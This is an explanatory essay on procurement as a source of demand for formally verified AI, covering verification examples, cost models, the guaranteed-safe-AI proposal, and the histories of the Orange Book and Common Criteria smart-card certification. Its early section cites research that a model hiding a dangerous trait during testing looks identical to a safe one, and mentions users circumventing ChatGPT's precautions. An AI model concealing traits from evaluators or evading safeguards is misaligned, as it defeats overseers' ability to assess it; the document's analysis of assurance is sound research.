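# Enterprise and government procurement as a source of demand for verified AI

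## What verified AI could mean and how a buyer creates demand for it

Procurement is how an organisation buys goods and services under fixed rules, through, for example, a ministry's tender, a bank's list of approved suppliers or a hospital's software contract. A large buyer can use those rules to get companies to make a product they otherwise wouldn't. Some people hope procurement will do this for verified AI, meaning an AI system for which someone has mathematically proved at least one stated property of the model, its outputs or the software around it.

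The hope is that procurement can create the demand for verified AI that the ordinary market does not. Proofs are expensive, but customers see much the same demonstrations and test scores whether or not a product has one. They therefore have no reason to pay more for the proven product, and the company that paid for the proof bears the expense. Customers also have limited reason to look harder, because other people bear part of the harm from a failure. When a hospital's AI service leaks records, for example, the patients suffer at least as much as the hospital.

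Research on AI testing gives some support to the claim that buyers cannot tell. BIML (2026), a research institute for machine-learning security, argues that no existing tool for measuring AI security works, and that organisations relying on these tools wrongly believe they are covered. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a dangerous trait during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so good test results cannot establish that the trait is absent. They think tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as demographic bias or robustness to specified disturbances.

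The exceptions would be defence ministries, banks, cloud companies and regulated industries. They have much to lose and buy in quantity, and some employ engineers who can specify what a system must do and check a supplier's evidence themselves. Buyers with such engineers could tell whether a supplier has actually proved what it claims to have proved.

There may be few independent evaluators for AI. Hatheway (2026) writes in the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. Checking a proof about ordinary software takes a different kind of specialist, though, and some government bodies have those. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) set the agenda for an August 2026 meeting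 on using formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, to secure AI-enabled national security systems. The agenda is evidence of government interest, but not of plans to buy verified systems.

### Proving that a program never pays twice

Suppose a company wants its payment program never to pay the same invoice twice. Formal verification means proving, in steps a machine can check, that the program satisfies a written specification. If c(i) is the number of times the program has paid invoice i, the specification here is that c(i) must be at most 1 for every invoice i and every possible sequence of requests.

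The program keeps a list of the invoices it has paid. When it receives a request to pay invoice i, it refuses if i is on the list. Otherwise, it pays and adds i to the list. To prove the specification, an engineer shows that c(i), the number of times invoice i has been paid, is always 1 for invoices on the list and 0 for all others. This is true at the start, when the list is empty and no invoice has been paid. If it is true before a request, it is also true afterward, because either the invoice is on the list and nothing changes, or its count goes from 0 to 1 and it joins the list. Therefore, no sequence of requests can make the program pay an invoice twice.

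A tester would try some sequences and hope that the rest behave the same way, but they often don't. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites studies in which deployed software failed in code that the tests had run, but not in a way that exposed the defect.

But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. A program that never paid anybody would also meet it, so the company needs to add a requirement that valid invoices lead to payment. A supplier who sends one bill under two invoice numbers will still collect twice. The proof also assumes that the program pays an invoice and records the payment in a single step. If the power fails between the two, or two copies of the program read the list at the same moment, the company can pay twice even though the proof is valid.

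An experiment with compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, shows both the value and the limits of proof. According to the National Academies, Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated C programs to several compilers and compared the results. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. In CompCert, whose core algorithms the French laboratory INRIA had verified, they found only a handful, all in the unverified part.

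Assurance, a wider term than verification, means justified confidence that a system behaves as required, based on evidence such as proofs, tests, audits or records of how the supplier worked. Buyers want assurance, and proof is one expensive way to get it. The expense also recurs, because someone has to redo part of the proof when the threat, the program or its surroundings change. The National Academies give the example of an encryption program that is provably correct but that attackers can break by measuring how long it takes to run, once researchers have discovered such attacks.

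### Proven software around a model

A supplier could accurately call four different things "verified AI". The most conventional is the ordinary software around a model. Access control determines who may send the model a query, a sandbox limits what an AI agent can touch, and inference code computes the model's answers from its weights, the numbers fixed in training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties that engineers might prove about this software: that an agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data, that several agents on shared machines cannot cross the boundaries between them, and that an audit log is complete. Strict boundaries between agents would require verified compilers or language runtimes.

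Work on the AI-specific parts has begun. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a recently started project to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees. Imperial College London, EPFL and others are working on it with funding from the British research agency ARIA. Inference software saves time and memory by reusing work across requests that begin with the same text and by processing many requests together. A mistake in doing this could let one customer's data reach another customer on the same chip. Keystone's researchers want to prove that the fast, complicated version computes what the simple mathematical definition specifies.

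In a June 2026 study, the American research organisation RAND examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page. Another RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes a design for facilities that could protect model weights against the most capable states. The design combines one-way data links with formally verified protocols for traffic between separate zones. Operators would have to accept fixed software and limited connectivity, which an intelligence agency might tolerate but most companies would not.

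Verifying the software around a model, such as its sandbox, is probably the closest to a saleable product, because engineers have already formally verified compilers and operating-system kernels. This doesn't verify the model's answers, so a model in a perfectly verified sandbox can still give bad medical advice.

"Verifiable AI" often also means that a supplier can prove it ran a stated computation on a stated model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys this work. Such a proof lets a customer confirm which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

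### Outputs checked against formal rules

A supplier can check each answer as the model produces it, without proving anything about the model itself. Suppose a shop allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, and its chatbot generates an answer telling a customer she can have her money back on day 45. Software translates the answer into logic (days = 45, refund = yes), and a solver compares it with the rule (refund only if days ≤ 30), finds a contradiction and blocks the answer. Amazon Web Services sells such a product, and its scientist Byron Cook discussed policy checks alongside verified infrastructure in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

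The solver's logic is sound, but its results also depend on the translation step and the written policy. If the translation step converts "six weeks" to six days, the solver approves a wrong answer. It also enforces any errors the shop made when writing down its policy.

Some AI outputs can be checked without first being translated from prose. When a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, a small, well-understood checker can confirm the proof, however unreliable the model is. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's call for proposals on this point: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This position is strong for code, but most of what companies ask of a chatbot is prose.

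### Proofs about a small neural network

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula, so mathematicians can prove things about it. The property to be proved, called the specification, is usually that every input in a stated range produces an output within a stated set. For a network that controls a pump, the specification might be that the pump never exceeds half speed when the water level is below one metre.

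Verification tools analyze a whole range of inputs at once. Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, a switch used in many networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each compute max(0, x), and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0. A tool that tracks only ranges puts each neuron between 0 and 1 and the output between −1 and 1, so it can't even prove that the output stays below one half. An exact tool avoids this by considering the on and off cases of each switch separately, but fifty undecided switches can give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good tools discard most of them early, but large networks are still hard to verify, and a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds them.

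Figures on how far formal verification of AI has progressed are hard to find. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases, for properties such as local robustness (small changes to an input do not change the answer), but it is an unsigned web page and so a weak source. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* stated some years ago that the vast majority of machine-learning models do not lend themselves to formal verification, even though Galois sells formal verification and would gain from saying otherwise.

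The abstract of a June 2026 PLDI keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, claims methods that certify properties of frontier systems, including secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Improving on benchmarks is a modest standard, so a buyer would want to know whether a given certificate covers every conversation or only a sample from a stated distribution.

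### A guarantee for a whole system

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give verified AI its most ambitious meaning. They want AI systems to carry a quantitative safety guarantee of the kind society expects for aircraft or nuclear plants, and they do not think testing can provide one. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day.

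A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This certificate is ideally a proof, and otherwise a bound on the probability of violation. The AI may remain a black box. The verifier needs the world model because harm happens outside the computer. Without it, the verifier could relate the AI's inputs to its outputs but could not determine whether those outputs would injure people.

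"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades both the world model and the specification by how much safety each would give. World models run from level 0 (none at all), through causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans want in all contexts. Level 3 specifications, which are hand-written rules for limited properties, are routine for engineers who design robot and drone controllers. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful replaces this problem with another, since nobody can yet reliably read a black-box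 model's beliefs.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit, including the uncertainty. By their formula, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent, which is too low for any ministry to pay for. A guarantee worth buying requires a very good model or a very short task.

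The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticises the programme, comparing it with the modelling that structural engineers use for bridges and concluding that it goes far beyond anything in industrial use. A proponent replied in the comments that AI systems would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026 and that many safety applications would follow. The reply addresses how hard proofs are to produce, but not who would write the world model and the specification, which is the harder part for general-purpose assistants. In 2026, a guarantee for a whole general-purpose system is still a research aim, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supports in Britain.

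### When proof pays the supplier

Whichever of these products a company considers, it faces the same sum. Let n be the number of paying buyers and m the extra amount each pays for the proof over the product's life, after subtracting any extra cost of serving that buyer. Let F be the cost of the first proof, k the number of later releases and R the cost of reverifying each one. Building the proven version pays if

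n × m > F + k × R.

In a hypothetical case, the first proof costs $20 million, each reverification costs $3 million, and the supplier releases one new version a year for four years. The total cost is $20 million + 4 × $3 million = $32 million. If each buyer pays a premium of $100,000 over the four years, the supplier needs more than 320 buyers to make a profit on verification, which a company with a good product might find.

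AI companies do not release once a year. With monthly releases over the same four years, k is 48.

| Invented case | F | R | k | Buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly releases | $20m | $3m | 4 | more than 320 |
| Monthly releases | $20m | $3m | 48 | more than 1,640 |
| Monthly, first proof free | $0 | $3m | 48 | more than 1,440 |
| Monthly, cheap reverification | $20m | $0.25m | 48 | more than 320 |

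Monthly reverification makes up $144 million of the $164 million, so making the first proof free hardly helps. To get back to 320 buyers, the supplier has to cut the cost of each reverification to a twelfth of what it was.

Most of the recent good news about AI-written proofs concerns the cost of a first proof. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of security code in the Linux kernel faster than would be feasible by hand. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with consumer AI subscriptions produced a verified stack, from application down to chip design, in five weeks. Its author, a formal-methods specialist, took the measurements himself and does not claim that others could repeat the result. Still, both projects suggest that first proofs may become much cheaper. Whether later releases of a commercial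 product will become cheap to reverify is a separate question. AI may help more there, since much of an old proof should survive a small change.

A supplier can also reduce k, the number of releases counted, because only changes to the verified part, or to something its proof relies on, count. A company can replace the model inside a sandbox every month without changing the sandbox, but a proof about the network itself lapses with each retraining. k therefore tends to be lower for proven software around a model than for guarantees that depend on the model's own behaviour.

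### What a buyer can do

Buyers can change this calculation in several ways. The most direct is to build for their own use. The buyer then pays F and R itself and recovers them by avoiding failures, without having to convince a customer. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Amazon Web Services applies formal methods to its own distributed systems on this basis. Only organisations with many engineers and very large exposure to failures can do this.

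Under a research contract, the buyer pays for all or part of F, as RAND did for the Linux code and ARIA did for Keystone. The contract produces a proof and often a trained team. Unless someone pays for k × R after the contract ends, the proof will describe an old version within a year or so.

A buyer can create demand by promising to buy a set quantity at a set price if a product meeting its specification appears. The supplier then knows, before spending anything, how much revenue it will receive if it succeeds. But the buyer must write the specification years ahead, and for AI it may end up committed to paying for a proof of the wrong property.

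A scoring preference is a milder option, in which the buyer scores bids on proof as well as price and performance. If a rival without a proof can make up the lost points by cutting its price by 5 per cent, the proof is worth 5 per cent of the price to a bidder, and m can be no larger than that.

Finally, a buyer can make proof a mandatory requirement. This would be the strongest instrument if buyers always enforced it, because every supplier that wanted the business would have to pay for the proof, and n would become the buyer's whole demand. In practice, buyers grant waivers that let them purchase a noncompliant product when the compliant one is late, expensive or out of date, and suppliers know this when they decide whether to invest. In the yearly example, a supplier with 400 prospective buyers takes in $40 million if they hold to the requirement and spends $12 million on reverification,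 which leaves $28 million to cover a first proof of $20 million. If the buyers waive the requirement, the supplier loses the $20 million. The investment makes sense only if the supplier is more than 71 per cent sure that the buyers will hold to the requirement, and it must judge this before it has a product to sell. The US military put suppliers in this position in the 1980s with the Orange Book, its standard for secure computers.

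## The Orange Book and the US military's demand for proven operating systems

The Orange Book was a US Department of Defense standard for grading the security of computer systems. The Department published it in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, and the nickname comes from its orange cover. The Department wanted computer companies to build systems that could safely hold information at several levels of secrecy, and it reserved the highest grade for systems with a formally verified design.

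The problem dates from the 1960s, when computers began to serve many people at once. Until then, an agency could process secrets by locking the computer in a vault and running one job at a time. On a shared machine, a secret file could be in memory at the same time as a program belonging to someone without a security clearance, and only the operating system kept them apart. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to use the same mainframes for all its flights, most of which were unclassified but a few of which were secret. A Defense Science Board panel led by Willis Ware of RAND concluded that the technology of the day could not provide a secure system of this kind.

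MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that in 1972 a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year for lack of secure shared computers, and asked for an $8 million research programme. The panel's central idea was a security kernel, a small program that checks every request to read or change data. Mistakes elsewhere in the operating system could then not leak secrets, so experts would need to analyse only the kernel. The panel assumed that once the research was done, the government would publish a specification and suppliers would build to it. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, finds the panel surprisingly silent about the commercial computer industry, which had many other customers to please.

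The main project, a version of the Multics operating system rebuilt around a kernel, never received full funding from the Air Force and collapsed in 1976. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for at least four other secure systems by the late 1970s. But the research contractors building them had no product line to put the results into.

Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and helped shift the Department's strategy from ordering secure systems to evaluating off-the-shelf products against published criteria. Walker wanted companies to build security in "as part of their normal product" and sell it to anyone. Schaefer writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Department also wanted to stop relying on special-purpose computers, which became fragile once manufacturers discontinued the hardware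 and the engineers who understood it moved on. Schaefer was chief scientist of the evaluation centre that the Department opened inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. The centre charged suppliers nothing and published a list of evaluated products for procurement officers to buy from.

### One scale for procurement officers

Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, was an Air Force officer with years of experience in defence procurement. He argued that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare rival technical designs, so they needed a single scale. They could then write a class into a tender and look up which products had reached it. His view prevailed over a competing proposal that would have let each supplier pick from lists of security features and kinds of evidence to suit the intended use.

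Each class on the Orange Book's scale added requirements to those of the class below. A C2 system had to identify each user, let the owner of a file decide who else could read it, and keep a record of who did what. It also had to make sure that a new file did not contain data left over from a deleted one.

B1 introduced mandatory access control, in which the system labels every file with a classification and every user with a clearance, and enforces rules that the file's owner cannot relax. At B2 these rules covered everything a user could reach, and the supplier had to write a formal model of the security policy and look for hidden ways of passing information that bypassed the rules. B3 required a tighter design and a convincing argument that the design followed the model. An A1 system was essentially a B3 system with a formal verification of the design instead of the convincing argument.

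Observers abroad, especially in Britain, disliked how the scale tied features to evidence. A buyer who wanted strong proof of a very simple device had no class to ask for, because A1 came only with the full set of military features. Those features made programs large. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), the first system to reach A1, had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 in trusted software outside it. The critics thought this size was part of why suppliers found even a design hard to prove.

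### What an A1 proof covered

The usual security model came from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the research organisation MITRE in the 1970s. The first of its two main rules is that nobody may read a file above their clearance. The second deals with programs that contain hidden hostile code. Suppose a general runs a word processor that secretly copies whatever it opens. The program runs with his clearance, so the first rule would not stop it from reading a secret plan and pasting it into an unclassified file. The second rule prevents this by letting a program that reads at one level write only at that level or higher.

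They then proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change of state obeys the rules, it stays secure however long it runs. The proof goes step by step, like the one for the payment program. To use this result, a supplier wrote a detailed specification of its kernel and proved that every operation in the specification obeyed the rules.

Real systems could not follow the rules entirely. The software that feeds a printer has to read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to an ordinary printer, which breaks the second rule. Designers exempted such programs and had to justify each exemption separately.

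The rules also left covert channels, which leak secrets without any program reading or writing anything it shouldn't. For example, most systems stop anyone from changing a file while somebody else is reading it. A hostile program with access to secrets can open an unclassified file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, while an accomplice with no clearance keeps trying to write to the file and learns each digit from whether the write succeeds. Engineers could slow these channels down but found it infeasible to remove them all.

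John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responds to any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest classification, and claimed that it would count as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether this example refutes the Bell-LaPadula model.

### The quarrel over unproven code

A1 required proof that the specification satisfied the security model, but not that the running program satisfied the specification. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, that also required suppliers to verify the source code. The drafters removed it in 1983. Schaefer says it made no sense to define a class beyond the state of the art, since they would have had to redefine it if code proof became practical.

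Code verification was far from practical. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a 1987 estimate, based on an encryption program of just over 4,000 lines, that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day. Probably fewer than 200 people had the training. A1-class kernels were much larger. One that Digital Equipment was writing at the time had almost 50,000 statements. Even if the rate had held for a program of that size, one specialist would have needed roughly 40 to 110 years to verify it.

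In 1985, Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called verifying only a system's design a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a program deserves no trust until someone has shown that the running code implements the verified design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote the specification and checked it for security.

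Peter Neumann, who led work on a provably secure operating system at the research institute SRI, defended design proof. He said that code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong", and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design. He also thought proving a system from top to bottom was unrealistic, because the supplier would be three or four versions ahead by the time the evaluators had finished. Code proof would have made reverification much more expensive.

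The System Development Corporation's experience supports Boyer and Moore's worry about separate teams. On an early military network, its programmers and mathematicians raced each other, and the programmers won. The code diverged from the detailed specification, which nobody updated, and the mathematicians derived their formal description from the finished code instead. A proof about such a description may repeat the program's mistakes.

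The company did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, where it taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians review the code. The two groups found problems early, as Neumann would have expected, but had to write and prove each specification about three times before it was usable. Blacker reached A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

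So design proof was a good way to find mistakes when the two groups worked together. That doesn't answer Boyer and Moore's question about what a buyer could conclude from the finished proof. A buyer could conclude that the design obeyed the model, but had to trust testing and review for the rest.

### Few suppliers climbed the scale

The planners expected suppliers to have their existing products evaluated at C2 and then move up. Staff at the centre called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. Suppliers would learn from it, then build the B2, B3 and A1 systems that the planners really wanted. The planners believed that mandatory controls were right for everybody, so they expected customers, including commercial ones, to follow.

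Lipner's table of completed evaluations shows how the result compared with this expectation. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the 1991 report *Computers at Risk*, describes the situation in October 1990.

| Class | Candidate the drafters had in mind in 1982 | Rated by October 1990 | Evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Unix | 1 | 1 |
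| C2 | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 13 | 32 |
| B1 | An older Honeywell system with labels added | 3 | 28 |
| B2 | Multics | 2 | 6 |
| B3 | The Multics redesign abandoned in 1976 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | SCOMP and other kernel projects | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 20 | 76 |

Of the 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1. Only four evaluations in fifteen years reached A1. Suppliers had successive versions of the same product evaluated, so there were fewer products than evaluations, and Lipner warns that these repeats exaggerate the growth of B1 in particular.

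SCOMP shows the difficulties faced by suppliers of the highest-rated systems. Its engineers found the approved proof tools slow and unable to process a complex specification completely, so they did much of the analysis by hand. The system then sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version for better hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would increase sales by at most 5 per cent over a B3 rating. That would have meant one or two extra copies if the new version sold about as well as the first. Honeywell stopped doing formal work and aimed for B3.

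Evaluation made the investment riskier, even at the lower classes. The drafters had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controls access to mainframe files, as an example of C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it C1, apparently because it did not clear old data before reusing storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. Other suppliers argued with evaluators over what counted as an "object" that needed protection, or had to write design documents that the Orange Book hardly mentioned at C2. A product took three to six years from development to release, and the rating often arrived after the supplier had replaced the product with a newer one.

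Systems in the higher security classes were therefore expensive, and out of date by the time they came to market. Buyers chose cheaper, newer products with less security, which kept sales of the secure systems low and their prices high.

### Why Digital cancelled its VAX kernel

Digital Equipment's security kernel for its VAX computers was the most serious attempt by a major supplier to sell an A1 system. Digital conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The company kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, off the company network, so that nobody could plant a backdoor. Customers began full trials in late 1989, and these went well. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. The developers never finished the formal specification, but they believed that the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

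Lipner, who later wrote about the history of the Orange Book, was the manager who decided to cancel the product. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than keeping an unprofitable product. Some of the developers thought there were enough potential users.

Both may have described the market accurately, because customers can be interested in a product without being ready to pay for it. Suppliers told the National Academies that customers often said which security features they would like, but did not say they would refuse to buy a product without them.

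Digital also blamed export controls. The State Department had to approve each foreign sale of a system rated B3 or A1, and the developers expected this to interfere with many sales, even to close NATO allies. The National Academies found that the government had reviewed about 15 such applications a year over three years and granted every one. That record understates the effect because it omits the sales and products that companies never attempted. Major suppliers earned about half their revenue abroad, and a multinational customer that could not use a system in every country might not buy it at all. However, American buyers bought very few highly rated systems even though they needed no export licence.

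Delay did more visible damage, because by 1989 the VAX model for which Digital had designed the kernel was slow and expensive compared with the company's newest machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. Digital had also designed the system for people sharing one computer through terminals, but much of the world had moved to individual workstations.

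Digital planned to fix all this but was not convinced that sales would ever cover the cost. The missing features put off buyers, and Digital would not add them without more buyers. A large advance order might have justified the work, but the Department of Defense had offered suppliers criteria and free evaluation, with no promise to buy.

### Requirements that buyers did not enforce

The interviewee who gave MacKenzie and Pottinger SCOMP's sales figure also recalled government tenders that implied strong security, but said the requirements "would be waived, watered down" afterwards. The National Academies reported a broader version of the same complaint, that agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, useful and compatible with what they had.

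The National Academies also looked at 30 requests for proposals from 1989, ten from defence organisations and twenty from civil agencies. Five contained no security requirement. Five of the ten defence requests referred to official security standards, but three of those five did not specify an Orange Book class. The sample is small and the committee chose it, so it can't establish how often the military ignored its own standard. It does show that a supplier reading tenders in 1989 would have found little sign of demand for A1.

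Suppliers helped weaken requirements. Procurement rules let them object that a strict condition limited competition, and the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no available product met it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to create a new product through a procurement requirement, because the requirement is easiest to challenge at the start, when no product complies.

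The Air Force also bought software before it had been evaluated. In February 1990 the database company Sybase released its Secure Server, which had been in development for five years and was designed to meet B1. The centre could not rate it because the criteria for databases were still in draft. Rather than wait another year for a certificate, the Air Force adopted it for a system that monitored and controlled the Military Airlift Command's flights around the world. The same command had asked for secure shared computing twenty years earlier.

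The military could create a market when it placed orders, as the NSA did in the same period with its secure telephone programme, STU-III. The NSA brought suppliers into the design. Five competed, and three went on to make products less than three years after the contracts. The price per telephone fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000. In 1990 the Department bought several thousand and planned to lend most of them to defence contractors, since a secure telephone is useless unless the person at the other end has one too. The STU-III suppliers had a customer that was buying, though they were making encryption devices with years of research behind them and did not have to prove an operating system.

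### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a national security committee issued a policy requiring federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. The slogan was "C2 by '92". Lipner suggests that the government may have settled for C2 because of the shortage of products at the higher classes.

The number of evaluations then rose. The centre completed 56 of the 76 after 1990, including 17 in 1994, the busiest year. Lipner says the demand side of the policy worked "by default". Most suppliers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies complied by buying what they would have bought anyway, and would have had trouble finding a commercial operating system that hadn't been evaluated.

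This was possible because C2 asked for features that ordinary customers could use, such as individual logins and activity records. A supplier could include them in its standard product and spread the cost over all its sales. Competition also helped make them common. The National Academies estimated that a supplier could charge extra for a new security improvement for only a year or two before customers expected it from everyone. This discouraged suppliers from pursuing A1, because a year or two of higher prices could not cover the cost of a proof.

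Compliance could also be rather nominal. In 1996 the military was buying Microsoft's Windows NT in growing numbers, but the system's C2 rating covered only stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

Commercial customers did not want to go beyond C2, because the higher levels required mandatory access control and companies had no elaborate system of clearances to enforce. Banks worried more about who could change an account than about who could read it. Civil buyers also did not think their enemies were as capable as the military's.

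The abuses companies suffered mostly came from authorised people. The National Academies give the example of an employee who uses his access to billing records to reduce certain customers' bills for a fee. Every step is within his permissions, so labels and clearances would not stop him. A corporate security officer would have preferred better logs and tools for spotting suspicious patterns.

Even military users struggled with mandatory controls. On ADEPT-50, an earlier system with a similar policy, Pentagon users kept creating files that they could not reopen, because the system gave each new file the combined restrictions of everything the user had opened in that session. The Naval Research Laboratory later tried the Bell and LaPadula rules on military email and, in Lipner's account, found the system almost unusable. The controls reportedly did work for the Air Force Data Service Center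 in the Pentagon, where programmers with Secret clearances built models that analysts applied to Top Secret data. The planners had mistakenly assumed that most computer users shared this kind of need, which involved a fixed arrangement between two known groups of users.

### Failure at the top and a higher minimum

Lipner finds it hard to call the Orange Book anything but a failure if its purpose was to create a rich supply of high-assurance systems. In 2014 the only such system still on sale was an updated SCOMP. He attributes this mainly to the small government market and to the fact that neither government nor commercial customers valued the specific changes the Orange Book required.

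He sees a stronger case that the Orange Book raised the minimum level of security. Most major suppliers sought C2 evaluations, and the features that C2 required are now common. But he leaves open whether suppliers would have added them without the Orange Book.

Companies developed RACF and its rivals in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the standard existed, because more people were sharing mainframes. This suggests that much of what C2 required would have arrived without the standard. But many people in the field told the National Academies that government policy had increased the supply of more secure systems. The policy's effect is most plausible for features that suppliers resisted, such as clearing storage before reuse, which slowed systems down and was invisible to customers. Even so, one of RACF's competitors had included that feature by 1984, so at least one supplier did not need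 a proof or a large government order to add it.

It is also uncertain how much the higher minimum improved security. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing weaknesses in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. By then governments were replacing the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international scheme that again let buyers ask for features and evidence separately. In 2014 the American body that runs the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because it judged that they did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

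## Evaluated chips for bank cards and passports

The higher grades of the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, have found a lasting market in chips for bank cards, passports, identity cards and electronic signatures. Like the Orange Book, though, the scheme did not make high-assurance operating systems sell. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certificates refer to one another, finds that 97 per cent of certified smart-card products reach at least the fourth of the scheme's seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Smart cards account for 72 per cent of all active certificates at those levels.

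### How a product gets its certificate

The supplier first writes a security target, a document describing the product, the threats it faces and the security functions that evaluators should examine. Most suppliers base it on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as a passport chip. The supplier then hires a private laboratory licensed by the national authority. The laboratory reads the design documents, checks the supplier's tests and tries to break the product's security.

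A certification body, such as the government agencies BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, reviews the laboratory's findings and issues a certificate, normally for five years. The vendor or a distributor starts the process, and BSI calls that party the "sponsor". The supplier pays for the evaluation, whereas Orange Book evaluations were free.

The EAL measures how much evidence the laboratory gets and how thoroughly it examines the product, not how many security features the product has. The counts of valid certificates below come from the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* and run into 2025.

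| Level | What it adds | Valid certificates |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the product's functions | 20 |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design and a basic search for weaknesses | 255 |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests and checks on how the supplier develops the product | 102 |
| EAL4 | The detailed design and source code | 373 |
| EAL5 | A design in structured notation and tests against more capable attackers | 353 |
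| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy and the hardest attack tests | 171 |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and a formal high-level design | 5 |
| Other or no level | | 507 |
| Total | | 1,786 |

Version 3.1 of the standard, which governed evaluations for most of this period, requires formal methods from EAL6 up. At EAL6 the supplier must write a mathematical model of the product's security policy and prove that a product obeying the model can't reach an insecure state. At EAL7 it must also write formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design, and prove that the two agree. Neither level requires a proof about the code, the same gap that Boyer and Moore complained about in the Orange Book's A1 class.

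Most certificates carry a plus sign, as in EAL4+, which means the supplier has added individual requirements from higher levels. Chip makers often take EAL4 or EAL5 and add the hardest grade of penetration testing, which EAL6 requires, without having to produce EAL6's formal model.

A certificate also covers only a stated configuration. For example, Austria Card's ACOS-ID passport chip has an EAL5+ certificate, with the hardest attack tests, for the newer protocols for communicating with a border reader. For an older protocol, whose keys come from data printed in the passport, it has an EAL4+ certificate without those tests.

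### How much of this market is for proof

*CC Statistics 2024*, an annual count by the Spanish evaluation laboratory jtsec, reports that 186 of the 382 products certified in 2024 reached EAL4 or higher. Of those, 136 were at EAL4 or EAL5, which do not require the supplier to prove anything. Only 50, or 13 per cent of the year's certificates, were at the two levels that require formal work, so this market pays mainly for skilled attack testing and careful review.

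Fifty in one year is still far more than the Orange Book's four A1 evaluations. Around 2008, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson wrote in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his textbook, that he knew of one smart-card operating system at EAL6. The portal now lists 176 products at EAL6 or EAL7. France certified 73 of them, Germany 60, the Netherlands 42 and Spain one.

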